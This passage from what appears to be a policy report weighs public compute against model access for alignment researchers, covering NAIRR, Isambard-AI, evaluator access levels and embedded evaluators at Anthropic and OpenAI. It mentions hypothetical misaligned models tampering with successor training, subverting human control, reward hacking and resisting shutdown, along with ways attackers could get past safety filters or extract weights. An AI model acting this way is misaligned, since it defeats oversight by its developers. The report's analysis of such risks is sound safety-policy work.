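As of September 2025, at least two reviewers read each proposal, according to the NAIRR Pilot (2025). A committee then matches successful projects to machines, and may reduce a project's request or move it to a different system. Every organisation that provides resources, including the companies, has a representative on this committee. Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can request that the other partners not see their proposals. An alignment researcher planning to look for flaws in a partner's product would have good reason to make that request.

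The process is quick for a research grant but slow for a short project. In 2024 applicants could usually expect an answer by the end of the month after they applied, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The 2025 procedure allowed up to three months, plus one to three weeks to set up accounts. The wait could therefore last as long as a MATS fellowship, so a mentor would have to apply in advance.

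Once the project has its GPU-hours, its jobs join a queue. The researcher writes a script stating how many GPUs a job needs and for how long, and a scheduling program starts the job when enough are free. Jobs that need many GPUs at once tend to wait longest. The centre usually deducts GPU-hours for every GPU a job reserves, even if some sit idle, so reserving 64 GPUs for two hours uses 128 GPU-hours.

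This arrangement suits long training runs better than exploratory work. An interpretability researcher often wants to look at some activations, change one and see the effect within seconds. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources* describes low use of large shared machines for AI, despite high demand for computing power. It suggests that AI researchers want immediate results, prefer interactive notebooks to queued scripts, and learn from training material that assumes they have a machine to themselves. Many would rather buy a weaker machine and leave it partly idle. The evidence is anecdotal but plausible, and funders could address this by keeping popular models loaded for many people to use at once. Bristol is preparing a service for running models on Isambard-AI, which might be used this way.

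Under the first NAIRR call, teams were to submit short updates after one and three months and a three-page final report, and they had to make all their results public. Projects were supposed to finish within six months, though a later version of the rules, reproduced by the listings service Granted AI, allows twelve.

NAIRR provided only computing and related resources. In its 2024 guidance, it told applicants to have other funding for the research itself, so they could not use an allocation to pay a student's stipend or an engineer's salary. The programme therefore helps people who already have a grant more than it helps newcomers.

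The UK sorts applicants by the size of their project. The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, lists three routes.

| Route | Main users | GPU-hours | Time limit | Equivalent in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and teams testing their code, from universities, companies and elsewhere | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | About 5 GPUs |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations developing products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | About 9 GPUs |
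| Innovator (closed to applications in January 2026) | Larger teams and partnerships, including academic ones | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | About 11 to 34 GPUs |

An Innovator award is large enough for serious work on a frontier-scale open-weight model. A Gateway award would run the big Llama model on sixteen chips for about 26 days, which is enough for many probing and steering experiments. Retraining the same model on 81 chips would use up the award in five days. When the government updated the guidance in June 2026, Gateway was the only one of the three routes still open to university researchers. The 38,400 GPU-hours a year needed by the laboratory in the earlier example would have been too much for Gateway and too little for Innovator. In the guidance, the government promises further routes for larger projects.

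### NAIRR's first three years

When NSF launched the pilot, its announcement listed research to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" as the first priority, alongside applications in health care and the environment. The first call for proposals favoured work on testing and evaluation, interpretability, resistance to attack, and ways to make models respect safety guarantees and social values. The partners that helped to supply the programme included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models alignment researchers want to examine.

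Demand exceeded supply from the first round in 2024, when reviewers rated 50 projects favorably but the pilot had resources for only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects*. Twenty-seven of the chosen projects went to machines that NSF had funded and eight to Department of Energy systems, including the Summit supercomputer. Their topics ranged from the safety of language models to agricultural pests. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) directed researchers with the very largest projects to a separate competition for time on the department's newest machines.

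NAIRR awards vary widely in size. Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions an allocation of 5,000 hours. NVIDIA describes a team building AI models of molecules that received a cluster of 40 GPUs and another 200,000 GPU-hours on a national laboratory's machine. The second award was for chemistry, but it shows that NAIRR can support projects as large as the more demanding interpretability work requires.

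Official counts of NAIRR's users measure different things. NSF's two-year review reports more than 600 research teams since 2024, with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors taking part. When NSF announced a permanent operations centre, it reported more than 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), written for the supercomputer centre that will run the operations centre, puts the total for the first two and a half years at about 900 research teams and educators. Because a team can have more than one project and the last figure includes educators, the three figures are a poor guide to how fast the programme grew. None of them shows how many GPU-hours a typical team received.

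The operations centre is the clearest sign that the US government intends to keep NAIRR. In September 2026 NSF awarded US$35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run a single national portal, train and support users, bring together the agencies and companies that provide resources, and move the pilot's functions into a permanent programme. Its listed duties do not include buying processors. Even the whole award, at US$3 per GPU-hour, would rent only about 270 H100s running continuously for five years.

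Coordination can still be worth paying for. Researchers often struggle to move their code from one type of machine to another, and a project that wastes half its allocation on failed jobs gains as much from an engineer who can prevent those failures as from twice the hours. NSF had already acted on this on a small scale in June 2025, when it gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center extra money to support 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 system. But a portal cannot relieve a shortage of GPUs, and NAIRR still depends on what its partners choose to contribute and on machines that NSF funds separately.

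More of the new money may go to hardware through the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a US$100 million programme that NSF announced in August 2026. It will bring together state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists to widen access to computing and data. The budget must cover the whole country and also pay for training a technical workforce, so each hub's usefulness to alignment researchers will depend heavily on what its partners add.

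The government's stated reasons for funding NAIRR have also shifted. NSF's two-year review presents it mainly as a source of economic growth and American leadership in AI, though Bruch lists progress in interpretability, security and trust among the programme's goals. Alignment researchers can still apply, but they now compete in a programme with many other priorities.

### Britain's two supercomputers

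The British government bought its own machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-family GPU with a conventional processor. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. The first stage of AIRR cost £250 million, and the government expects to have spent about £350 million on the two clusters by 2030.

London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the first stage for the government and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" compared with the years that public infrastructure usually takes (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Canada's computing project was smaller but ran one to two years late. Universities were the heaviest users of the British machines, with 414 projects from 43 institutions.

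In the consultants' survey of AIRR users, the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed for access, and about two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who had received computing time and would like more. The survey also leaves out applicants whom the programme turned down. A companion study estimated that the UK's public spending on AI compute returns about £6 for every £1, mostly through economic growth. This figure is of little help in deciding whether to fund alignment research, because a method for detecting deception in a model could be worth far more than its sales, or have no sales at all.

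Accounts conflict on whether AIRR has enough capacity. London Economics judged that it met users' demand during the period studied, but noted early signs of strain as the government allotted more computing time to start-ups through Sovereign AI, its venture fund. The University of Bristol said that every call for access to Isambard-AI in its first year was oversubscribed. Both can be true if the programme kept spare capacity by giving applicants less than they asked for, or if demand rose after London Economics finished collecting data. By either account, an alignment researcher applying in late 2026 faces more competition than one who applied at the start.

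Bristol counted about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in that first year. If they had all used the machine equally all year, each project would have had about five chips and each user fewer than one and a half. Most projects do not run all year, so actual shares at any moment were larger. But the average still shows that a national supercomputer serving all of science is divided into many small allocations.

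The machines are also losing ground to newer ones. In November 2025 Isambard-AI ranked 11th among the world's most powerful supercomputers and Dawn ranked 92nd. A year later they had dropped to 15th and 117th. The ranking uses a standard numerical test that is a poor guide to performance on AI work, and neither machine had become slower. But the best open-weight models keep growing, so a government has to buy a new supercomputer every few years to keep its researchers near the frontier. The UK has promised to multiply AIRR's capacity by twenty by 2030 and to build a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

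The government also asked Technopolis, another consultancy, to estimate future needs. It put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and expected it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031, about a thirtyfold rise. The current figure is hard to reconcile with existing hardware, because it would take around four million H100s running nonstop, and Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million chip-hours a year. Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. Some of these numbers must measure different things, and a funder should not use them to decide how large a machine to buy.

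The Technopolis study found that national facilities account for just under a third of the computing that academics use. The true share may be lower, because Technopolis warned that its survey probably over-represented people who already used national machines. Almost half of the users surveyed had access to a local or private cluster, and companies rely heavily on commercial clouds. References to AI in research grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 per cent in five years, though probably from a low base. Alignment researchers will therefore have to compete for public compute with a growing number of people in other disciplines.

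### How much goes to safety research

The headline figures for NAIRR and AIRR do not separate interpretability, evaluation or other safety work from everything else. Under its rules, NAIRR will publish each project's title and abstract with the investigator's name and affiliation. Someone could classify the abstracts by topic, but the rules do not require NAIRR to list GPU-hours, the models studied or the resulting papers. Counting projects without their GPU-hours could be badly misleading, because one large training project can use as much computing as dozens of probing studies. The organisations that run the machines collect usage data and share it centrally, so NSF could publish a breakdown without asking researchers for anything new.

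Research grants give a rough idea of what such a breakdown might show. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* reviewed a random sample of proposals that NSF's computing directorate funded between 2018 and 2022. It estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of annual AI funding went to "trustworthy AI", which includes interpretability, robustness, privacy and fairness. Robustness, meaning reliable behaviour under unusual or hostile conditions, received the most, at about 6 per cent. If NAIRR's 800 projects followed the same pattern, 80 to 120 would be on trustworthy AI, and fewer would count as alignment research. The true number could be higher, since the pilot's first call gave these subjects priority, or lower, since later users came from many other fields.

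The machines have supported some relevant work. Bates describes doctoral students who used a NAIRR system called DeltaAI to evaluate compressed language models, which are smaller and cheaper to run. Of the five projects in NSF's two-year review, one tested whether attackers could make coding assistants insert malicious code, and another was the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for studying the internals of large models. A third tested how well AI systems handle knots in a simulated environment, which counts as evaluation but has little to do with safety. NSF chose these five to showcase the programme, so they are not a representative sample of its projects.

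Britain's AI Security Institute is a prominent safety user of Isambard-AI. It has relied on the machine since the pilot phase for work that includes everyday coding, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). The programme for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026) included a session on AI security, with speakers from the institute and King's College London. The institute's use is valuable, but it is weak evidence of whether an ordinary university group can get time on the machine for alignment research.

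Some public calls for proposals have left safety out. In mid-2025, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited university and public-sector researchers to propose ambitious short projects in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. A safety researcher might have fitted a proposal under fundamental AI research or defence and national security, but would have had to present it as something other than safety research. Because reviewers judge how well a project matches the call, a funder's choice of priorities can exclude alignment research even when computing time is available.

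Grants that combine money and compute for a named purpose avoid this problem. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, for the first round of the Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or fewer than one in thirteen. Not all applicants needed large machines, and many worked in subjects such as economics and learning theory. But the response suggests that researchers would use a share of a public supercomputer reserved for alignment research.

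### Other public and philanthropic clusters

Other governments share computing power differently. Empire AI, a consortium of universities in New York State, has more than US$400 million from the state and private donors for a joint computing centre in Buffalo. Its members get a machine that none could easily afford alone and do not have to compete with the whole country for it, but researchers elsewhere do not benefit directly.

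European countries pool money through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers and awards time on them across borders. Its largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. Researchers in small countries can therefore get time on a machine that their own governments would never build. EuroHPC has also set up special access for start-ups and other small companies, so European academics, like British ones, share the newest machines with industry.

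India subsidises GPU use instead of concentrating its spending on a single machine. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private providers supply the GPUs and the government covers part of the price. By late 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 GPUs at an average of about 65 rupees (less than US$1) an hour. At that price, the laboratory that needs 38,400 GPU-hours a year would pay under US$30,000, compared with about US$115,000 at US$3 an hour. A subsidy avoids a long construction project, and the providers bear the risk that their chips become obsolete. But researchers still have to find the rest of the money, and the government owns none of the hardware when the payments end.

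The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, warns that some forms of public compute may simply subsidise the companies that already dominate the market. It recommends that governments keep their compute strategies free of industry lobbying and consider attaching conditions to users' access. Funders of alignment research could use such conditions to require that teams publish their methods and share the tools they train, so that other groups do not have to use GPU-hours repeating the same work.

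The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that supplied computing for Schmidt Sciences' grantees, runs a much smaller cluster of 80 A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. AI safety researchers can use it free. Running without interruption, 80 chips supply about 700,000 GPU-hours a year, or 1.5 per cent of Isambard-AI's total, and each A100 is slower than the chips in Bristol. But applicants to the cluster do not have to compete with climate scientists or start-ups, and its reviewers know the field. Governments could also support alignment research cheaply by reserving time on machines they already have. If the UK reserved 2 per cent of Isambard-AI, it would provide more computing than this entire cluster.

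### Public machines and company clusters

Public capacity remains small next to what companies have. AIRR's two clusters had about 6,472 AI chips in April 2026, the same number as when the programme opened nine months earlier, according to a parliamentary answer by Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI said in 2025 that its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, had 200,000 GPUs, about thirty times as many, and companies have continued to build since. Even the government's 2030 target of twenty times AIRR's present capacity would equal only about 130,000 of its current chips.

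Academics therefore cannot expect to use public machines to train models that compete with the leading companies' products. But alignment researchers mostly study models that someone else has trained, which takes much less computing. Retraining the largest Llama model needs 81 chips, about 1.5 per cent of Isambard-AI, so the machine could in principle run more than 60 such experiments at once if it ran nothing else. The size and length of allocations currently limit research on open-weight models more than the size of the supercomputer does, and changing allocations costs far less than building a new supercomputer.

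Isambard-AI has over 500 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for any language model now in use, but its operators cannot load closed models.

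## The case for securing access to the models first

A university cannot look inside the closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude, even with more chips and researchers. Nobody sells that access, so advocates of this approach want funders to secure it before they fund compute or people.

### What outsiders miss

Some behaviour appears only in the most capable models, and most of those are closed. Seven of the twelve AI researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed for their 2023 study mentioned abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack. One wanted to know how a model keeps track of stand-in names, as when a user says that X will mean sunflowers and then talks about X. GPT-4 did this easily. An open model with 20 billion parameters struggled, which made the researcher doubt that its mechanism was worth studying. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, but the problem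 returns whenever a closed model gains an ability that no open one has.

Outsiders also lack the training history they need to interpret a result. Suppose a model writes that it does not want to be shut down. One interviewee pointed out that this is worrying if the tendency arose unprompted, but less so if the developer's training data encouraged it. A researcher who sees only the finished model cannot tell which happened. Missing information of this kind has led to errors in published work. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to a particular training method, then learned that the developer had never used that method on it.

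Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release, when its developer may already have been using it internally for a long time. A misaligned model could do harm in that period, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the finished product. Apollo, which tests models for covert attempts to subvert their developers, now has staff working inside OpenAI, so it benefits from the policy it recommends, but its argument about timing still holds.

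Access can also be cheap for what it allows, since a single agreement could serve many research teams.

### What researchers asked for in 2023

Bucknall and Trager chose their twelve interviewees to cover a range of seniority, employers and subjects. Five were senior researchers, five doctoral students and two junior researchers. Six worked on alignment, four on evaluation and two on interpretability. Most interviews lasted about half an hour and combined standard questions with open follow-ups on how the researchers used models, what access they needed and how that might change. Bucknall and Trager transcribed the interviews and sorted the notable quotations by theme.

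Seven interviewees, all mainly based at universities, said access decided which projects they took on. One said their lab had settled for other projects to avoid the limitations. Another wanted to compare two kinds of fine-tuning, but OpenAI's service offered only one. Eight complained of missing information about the models, and one described a developer swapping the model halfway through a study without telling anyone. The study interviewed twelve hand-picked people, so it cannot show how common these problems are, but it does identify abandoned projects that a survey of published papers would miss.

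The access they needed varied by subject:

- **Evaluation** needed the least. Researchers could do useful work by sending many prompts and reading the replies, though they also wanted fine-tuning and facts about how the developer had trained the model.
- **Alignment**, which Bucknall and Trager define narrowly as methods for making models behave as users want, depended on fine-tuning. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers in their sample used it.
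- **Robustness** needed fine-tuning, token probabilities and gradients.
- **Interpretability** needed the most. Researchers had to read and change both weights and activations, and one said that at the current level of understanding "you'd need everything".

Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a research API, a version of their commercial service with extra functions for trusted researchers. It would show token probabilities and let researchers choose how the model picks each token. Researchers could also fine-tune models, and developers would explain exactly what the fine-tuning does. Old model versions would stay available so that others could repeat experiments. Researchers could compare families of models that differ in only one respect, such as size, and would learn more about each model's training.

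The proposal left out access to weights and activations because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. Several interviewees agreed that the methods were immature. One said that nobody would know what to do with the activations of the largest models, and much interpretability work at the time used toy models. The argument about immature methods has since weakened, because by 2025 OpenAI's own researchers were using sparse autoencoders to trace emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. A research API built to the 2023 design would serve evaluators well today, but interpretability researchers would gain little from it.

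### Three levels of access for evaluators

Outside evaluation has since gained a basis in EU regulation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues proposed a definition with three access levels, which cover information and time as well as the model itself.

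| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, reasoning text, versions saved during training, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, safety measures, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
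| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the safety filters' responses | Adds technical settings and detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 working days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to the filters | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

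Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code and AL2 as "clearly within reach" for developers now. Even AL1 gives far more access than ordinary customers get, since no company sells a version of its best model without refusal training. It is also more than some professional evaluators have had. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week, a quarter of the time the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations.

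The boundary between AL2 and AL3 matters most for interpretability. Charnock and colleagues class a limited view of activations as grey-box access, but their detailed list for AL2 leaves it out. A later study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses the same levels but includes selected activations in AL2. An evaluator with AL2 could build a probe under RUSI's reading, but under the original list she would need AL3, which Charnock and colleagues call experimental.

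The match with the Code is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. They also worked from public information, so they may have missed more generous private arrangements. The larger limitation for universities is that the Code covers evaluations of specific risks, so a professor who wants to study how deception develops during training would have trouble using it to get access to a model.

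### Schemes for using a model and schemes for studying it

Most company schemes for academics offer a model as a research tool. The largest, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, offers free accounts to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers by the end of 2027, starting with 10,000 in summer 2026. Applicants must work at selected universities with high research activity. Each applicant can invite up to four colleagues, who count towards the total, so the scheme could reach as few as 20,000 separate research groups.

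According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, each academic gets a year of roughly what OpenAI sells for US$200 a month. At that price, the whole offer would be worth US$240 million. The offer is part of a commitment of more than US$250 million that also includes a separate US$50 million programme for research institutions, so OpenAI presumably values the accounts at less than the list price. The offer does not include access to weights and training data, which Axios describes as a central request from people who study AI itself.

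A biologist can use such an account to analyse genetic data, and an alignment researcher can use one to write code for an experiment on another model. Neither needs to know how the model behind the account works. The account is less suited to studying that model, because careful evaluation requires sending thousands of prompts through an API.

API credits are therefore more useful to evaluators. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to US$1,000 in credits, to use within a year. Anthropic gives free credits to researchers working on AI safety and alignment, and in 2025 it began a separate programme offering scientists, mainly in biology, up to US$20,000 in credits over six months. These credits can pay for many simple experiments. At US$10 per million tokens, the 7,600 replies needed to tell a refusal rate of 10 per cent from one of 12 per cent would cost US$38 if each reply took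 500 tokens. The same comparison would cost US$15,200 if each test ran an agent for 200,000 tokens.

Company fellowships also pay for people. For groups starting in mid-2026, Anthropic offered its safety fellows US$3,850 a week for four months and about US$15,000 a month for compute. At US$3 an hour, the compute money would buy 20,000 GPU-hours over the four months, five times what MATS gives its fellows. But Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-weight models and public APIs. Their advisers know the company's models well, but the fellows don't get the same access to those models.

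### Evaluators inside the companies

The deepest access goes to a few specialist organisations. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 several frontier companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. These embedded evaluators work inside a company but are employed by another organisation.

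Anthropic moved first, and in October began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions. Evaluators must not hold shares in the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish.

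Even without a veto, a company can keep some evidence private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but other scientists cannot check the reasoning as they could with an ordinary paper.

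OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering versions saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Each organisation has its own task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, and whether anyone would notice if a model tried.
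- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the aim as finding out how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.
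- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. For example, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

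| Scheme | Recipient | Access | Duration | Money or resources | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Individual researchers | Black-box, by API | 12 months | Up to US$1,000 in credits | Researchers publish their own results |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | 100,000 academics at selected universities | Black-box, through OpenAI's apps | 1 year | Account worth about US$200 a month | Researchers publish their own results |
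| Anthropic researcher credits | Safety and alignment researchers | Black-box, by API | Set by award | Free credits | Researchers publish their own results |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Scientists, mainly in biology | Black-box, by API | 6 months | Up to US$20,000 in credits | Researchers publish their own results |
| Anthropic fellowship | Fellows chosen by the company | Mainly open-weight models and public APIs | 4 months | US$3,850 a week, plus about US$15,000 a month for compute | Fellows aim to produce a public paper |
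| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Employee-like | Since October 2026 | No shares in Anthropic allowed | No veto; Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six Apollo staff | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records | 4 months | Tools and compute from OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce staff | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | 6 weeks | Workplace at OpenAI | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
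| METR at OpenAI | METR staff | Versions and records from one training run | First phase covers one run | Resources agreed with OpenAI | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire researchers | Model internals | Since November 2026 | Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI staff, with some public findings |

None of these schemes gives a university researcher white-box access to a current closed frontier model. Goodfire's agreement comes closest. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, and Goodfire's work appears to change that. But Goodfire is a company, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work, which seems fair, though he also repeats a report that Goodfire turned down a possible OpenAI takeover worth more than US$5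 billion.

The surest way for an academic to study a closed model's internals is still to work for its developer. Two of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviewees were academics on sabbatical at private firms. A sabbatical gives one person temporary access, but it does not let colleagues at the university check or continue the work.

### Why companies limit access

Companies give four main reasons for limiting access to their models: theft of the weights, misuse, loss of trade secrets and the demands on their staff. The RUSI study *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examined the security risks through three workshops and individual consultations with 39 experts, including people from the AI companies. Google, which had a stake in the subject, supported the project.

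In the best-known case of research access going wrong, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, and someone soon put the stolen weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Nobody can recall weights once strangers have copied them. A thief with the weights can also remove a model's refusal training and run it without supervision.

People can misuse a model without stealing its weights. A version without refusal training is useful for measuring dangerous abilities, but a dishonest evaluator could ask it for help with a cyberattack. Notes on how to get past a safety filter would be just as useful to an attacker who found them.

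Trade secrets can leak in less obvious ways. Researchers have worked out the width of a commercial model's internal layers from the token probabilities its API returned. Competitors can also train a cheaper model on a better one's replies. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another. Bucknall and Trager note that revealing even a model's size can give competitors a target to beat.

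Companies also limit access because it takes staff time, and this is perhaps the reason that most often affects small academic projects. Someone at the company has to prepare the model, answer questions and supervise the outside researchers, often while colleagues are rushing to release the model. A university group with a speculative idea has little to offer in return.

Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. In their ratings, reading a model's internals poses a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Changing those internals is the riskiest overall, because an intruder could plant a hidden flaw or remove safety controls. Even ordinary prompting poses a high risk that users will find ways around those controls, so companies already accept serious risks from their paying customers.

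The ratings are expert judgements, and most of the incidents Hurel and colleagues cite did not involve evaluators. Their categories are also broad. Reading internals covers both copying the weights, which gives away the model, and viewing a few activations, which may reveal very little. Changing internals covers both permanently editing a model that customers use and steering a separate copy for a few seconds. Much interpretability research needs only the safer activity in each pair, which a funder could point out when negotiating.

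### Running the analysis on the developer's machines

Developers could let outsiders study a closed model's activations without releasing its weights. The researcher would write and test the experiment on an open-weight model, then send the code to the developer. The developer's machine would run it on the closed model, check the output against agreed limits and return only the results. Much of the engineering for this already exists. The National Deep Inference Fabric, one of the NAIRR projects, lets researchers experiment remotely on the internals of open-weight models.

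A developer would need to release very little information for outside researchers to use the probe for evaluation awareness that Heidari and colleagues built. The developer's machine would run the probe's 16 pairs of prompts, compute the direction *v* and keep it. It would return one score for each new prompt, so a test with 1,000 prompts would release 1,000 numbers. Releasing the activations instead, for a single token per prompt at one layer of a model as wide as the largest Llama, would mean releasing about 16.4 million. Steering could work similarly, with the researcher choosing a layer and a strength and receiving only the model's replies.

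Such an interface would still reveal some information about the model. Researchers need to know roughly how many layers a model has before they can choose a layer to study, and one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees doubted that anyone could hide the architecture from users. Someone could also write a series of experiments that each return a few activations, then combine those activations. With enough of them, an attacker can estimate the model's weights. Developers would therefore have to limit what each experiment returns, log every request and cap the total.

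Those limits would also restrict research. Interpretability researchers often notice something odd while browsing activations and then design an experiment around it, but they could not browse freely through this interface. Training sparse autoencoders would be harder still, because the developer would have to supply the compute.

Other safeguards rely on hardware, buildings and contracts. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor where a program can use data without revealing it, even to the machine's owner. It could hide a developer's weights from the researcher, and the researcher's test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to pass. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to be more efficient to handle very large computations. For now, on-site work is more practical. Companies can give visitors accounts that expire automatically, record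 their sessions and stop files from leaving the room, much as other industries do for auditors.

Bucknall and Trager propose giving deeper access to researchers who have earned more trust, with a board independent of the company's own research deciding on each application. This would be fairer than leaving the choice to company staff, who may prefer projects that make their products look good. But a board would need rules about who counts as trustworthy, and researchers from unfamiliar institutions could struggle to meet them.

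These replies answer the security objections to probing a model, and to steering a separate copy of it, well enough. They are weaker for retraining with a custom objective, which takes more of the developer's compute and could produce a dangerous model. A funder negotiating for universities would do best to ask for probing and steering first.

### What money can obtain

A public funder can buy API credits today and can pay for fine-tuning where a developer sells it. It can also remove some of a company's practical excuses by paying for an engineer to maintain a research interface, a secure room near a university, or the security checks that visiting researchers need. Funders could pay the salaries of embedded evaluators so that they do not depend on the company they are judging. A shared legal team could negotiate one agreement for many universities, so that each does not have to start from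 scratch.

Researchers cannot get activations, unreleased models, training records or the right to publish without redactions through funding alone. The developer has to agree, and Anthropic and OpenAI earn far more from their models than any research funder could offer for access. Governments have other leverage because they buy AI services and help companies obtain land, electricity and computing power. They could ask for research access in return. Unless the law requires this access, a developer can change its mind and withdraw it.

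Legislation could give universities a right to have their experiments run on frontier models while the developers kept the weights. The EU's Digital Services Act already does something similar for the largest online platforms. It lets vetted researchers apply for internal data to study risks to society, and a national regulator decides whether they qualify. A law for frontier models would have to specify activations and steering, because developers could satisfy a vaguer right to "appropriate access" with an API key.

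## Is academic research short of people or of compute?

Advocates of funding people first and advocates of funding compute first disagree about whether academic researchers lack people or compute more. Some studies are surveys of what researchers say holds them back. Others compare the hardware used for published papers with the number of citations those papers received. Most of this work covers AI research in general.

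### A survey from before ChatGPT

The most direct evidence of a shortage of people comes from a mid-2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed conference paper, analysed the same answers. The project's archive, *Compute Survey 2022*, lists both publications under one survey, so they count as one piece of evidence.

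The team listed 27,172 people with US affiliations who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and added 3,894 people working on AI in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together less than 2 per cent of the list. Two-thirds of those who finished worked at universities.

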